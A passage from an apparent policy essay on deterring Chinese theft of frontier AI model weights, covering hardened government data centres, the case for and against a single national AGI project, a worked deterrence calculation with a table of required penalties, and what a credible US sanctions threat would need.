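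The measures he lists go well beyond storing the weights on a federal server. The data centres would have no outside network connection and would be guarded like the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in sealed rooms, several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the NSA would keep testing the defences. The computers that run the model for users would need the same protection as those that train it, since they also hold the weights. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* similarly describes fortress-like data centres modelled on the rooms where defence agencies handle highly classified material.

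Such sites would take years to build, as War on the Rocks (2025) points out, while new models arrive every few months. They would also contain foreign parts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from today's supply chain could have Chinese backdoors in its data centres. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, raises the further difficulty that government methods may not suit AI companies in every respect. A commercial model has to run on thousands of machines and answer millions of people, whereas a weapons design can stay in a vault.

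*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, is less sure that a government project would reduce the risk. It accepts that a single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but says the project might also provoke earlier and more serious attacks, before its defences were ready. If the project grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several companies put together. Forethought thinks the weights would be harder to steal and that China would try harder to steal them, and it doesn't know which effect would be larger.

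Deterrence depends on what Beijing believes a model is worth, even though the model's actual value to a thief depends on what it can do, whoever runs it. A national project would show China's leaders that Washington considered advanced AI decisive, and they might raise their own estimate. Forethought argues that better security would shut out weaker states and criminals, who cannot increase their efforts much, so a single project would probably do more to stop weights from spreading widely than to keep them from China.

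They also point out that the government could help or require several companies to reach a high standard without merging them. Most recent proposals take that approach. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that the government should make them. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat the companies' security as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, and the firms that run models for others, to secure their systems.

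The companies are also hiring from the intelligence agencies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The head of Strider, a security intelligence company, told the Financial Times that spies now target large technology firms "in the same way" as countries.

### A worked example

The deterrence condition from the beginning, *p* × *S* + *c* > *q* × *G*, can show how much a penalty would have to cost. Dividing the expected gain, less the cost of the operation, by the chance of a penalty gives the smallest penalty that deters. The example uses these figures, in dollars, which stand for how much the attacking state's leaders value each outcome:

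- **Gain:** $10 billion or $100 billion. Both are assumed. They far exceed the reported cost of training GPT-4, because a state might value a leading model for its military uses and for speeding up its own AI research.
- **Chance of success:** 60 percent against a company or an ordinary agency network, which is assumed; Aschenbrenner's expert said only that success against a company was likely. For a hardened government site it is 5 percent, assumed from within the expert's "single digits".
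- **Cost of the operation:** $10 million against the easier targets and $1 billion against the hardened site. Both are sourced, from RAND's limits for attackers at levels 4 and 5.
- **Chance of attribution:** 80 or 40 percent, both assumed.
- **Chance of a penalty after attribution:** 50 percent, which is assumed, or 10 percent, which is rounded from the count of about one indictment for every ten suspected state operations.

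| Target | Gain | Chance of attribution | Chance of a penalty after attribution | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $10 billion | 80% | 50% | $15 billion |
| Company | $10 billion | 40% | 50% | $30 billion |
| Ordinary agency network | $10 billion | 80% | 10% | $75 billion |
| Hardened government site | $10 billion | 80% | 10% | No penalty needed |
| Hardened government site | $100 billion | 80% | 10% | $50 billion |
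| Hardened government site | $100 billion | 80% | 50% | $10 billion |

In the first row, the expected gain is 60 percent of $10 billion, or $6 billion, and the chance of a penalty is 80 percent of 50 percent, or 40 percent. Subtracting the $10 million cost from the expected gain and dividing by 0.4 gives just under $15 billion. If sanctions on a contractor cost the Chinese state $50 million, also an assumed figure, the penalty would have to be about 300 times as large.

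A $20 billion penalty would be enough in the first and last rows and wherever no penalty is needed, but not in the others. Halving the chance of attribution doubles the required penalty. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is already making Chinese attacks harder to trace and punish, because Chinese model makers, unlike American ones, don't report criminal use of their models. In July 2026, up to eight AI agents broke into at least 85 accounts over four days in an attack on Taiwan's government, and investigators could not determine which model had driven them.

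In this example, an ordinary agency network is the worst place for the weights. It is as easy to enter as the company's network, and the United States is assumed to be much less likely to respond to a theft from it than to a theft from the company. Without much better security, government custody would leave the weights poorly defended and do little to deter theft.

Good defences make the theft unprofitable when the gain is $10 billion, because the operation costs more than its expected return. They are not quite enough when the gain is $100 billion. A state that thought a model could decide its military future might pay for a 5 percent chance of getting it, so deterring it would also require a penalty. That penalty would have to be $10 billion if the threat were fairly credible and $50 billion if Washington behaved as it usually has. Of the measures the United States has used against states,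 only broad financial or trade restrictions could plausibly cost China that much, and Washington has never imposed them on China for spying on American agencies.

### What a credible threat would need

Washington would have to threaten a response before any theft took place. A useful threat would cover copying an advanced model's weights from any American computer, whether it belonged to a company or an agency and whatever the thief wanted the weights for. Otherwise, a state could assume that the United States would see a theft from a federal laboratory as political espionage and leave it unpunished, as it had done with such espionage before.

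The threat would also need a target that China's leaders care about. Chinese AI companies that used the stolen model would be better targets than the hackers, because the companies have customers and investors to lose and want American chips. The United States could sanction these companies only if it could tell that they were using the model. Developers can train a model to give distinctive answers to secret prompts, which would help to identify a copy that a company offered to the public. But a thief could try to train those answers away, and the method would not help to identify a copy that the Chinese army ran on its own machines. In that case, the United States would have to threaten the Chinese state itself, by targeting its main intelligence service, its banks or its trade.

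A fast response would matter more than it did for stolen documents, because a leading model loses much of its value within a year or two. An indictment three years after the theft would come when the model was already obsolete. To save time, the Treasury could prepare the finding of a significant threat in advance, and the agencies and companies could also agree in advance on what evidence to publish.

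Washington would also have to keep the penalty separate from its other disputes with China. The Financial Times reported that officials shelved sanctions on the Ministry of State Security to protect the trade truce. If that is right, Beijing has reason to think it could bargain its way out of the next ones. A threat would be more believable if the United States had first reduced its dependence on Chinese rare earths, or if Congress had required the sanctions by law and left the president less room to trade them away. China would also have to believe that it could avoid the penalty by not stealing the weights, which is hard while the United States keeps imposing new restrictions on Chinese companies for other reasons.

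China would also ask whether the United States accepted the same limit. An American promise not to steal Chinese weights would make the demand easier to defend, as a similar American commitment on commercial espionage did in 2015. But the NSA would have to give up what it may consider one of the most important targets in the world, and neither side could easily check that the other had kept its word. Without such a promise, the threat would depend entirely on how much economic damage Washington was prepared to do, and to suffer in return.
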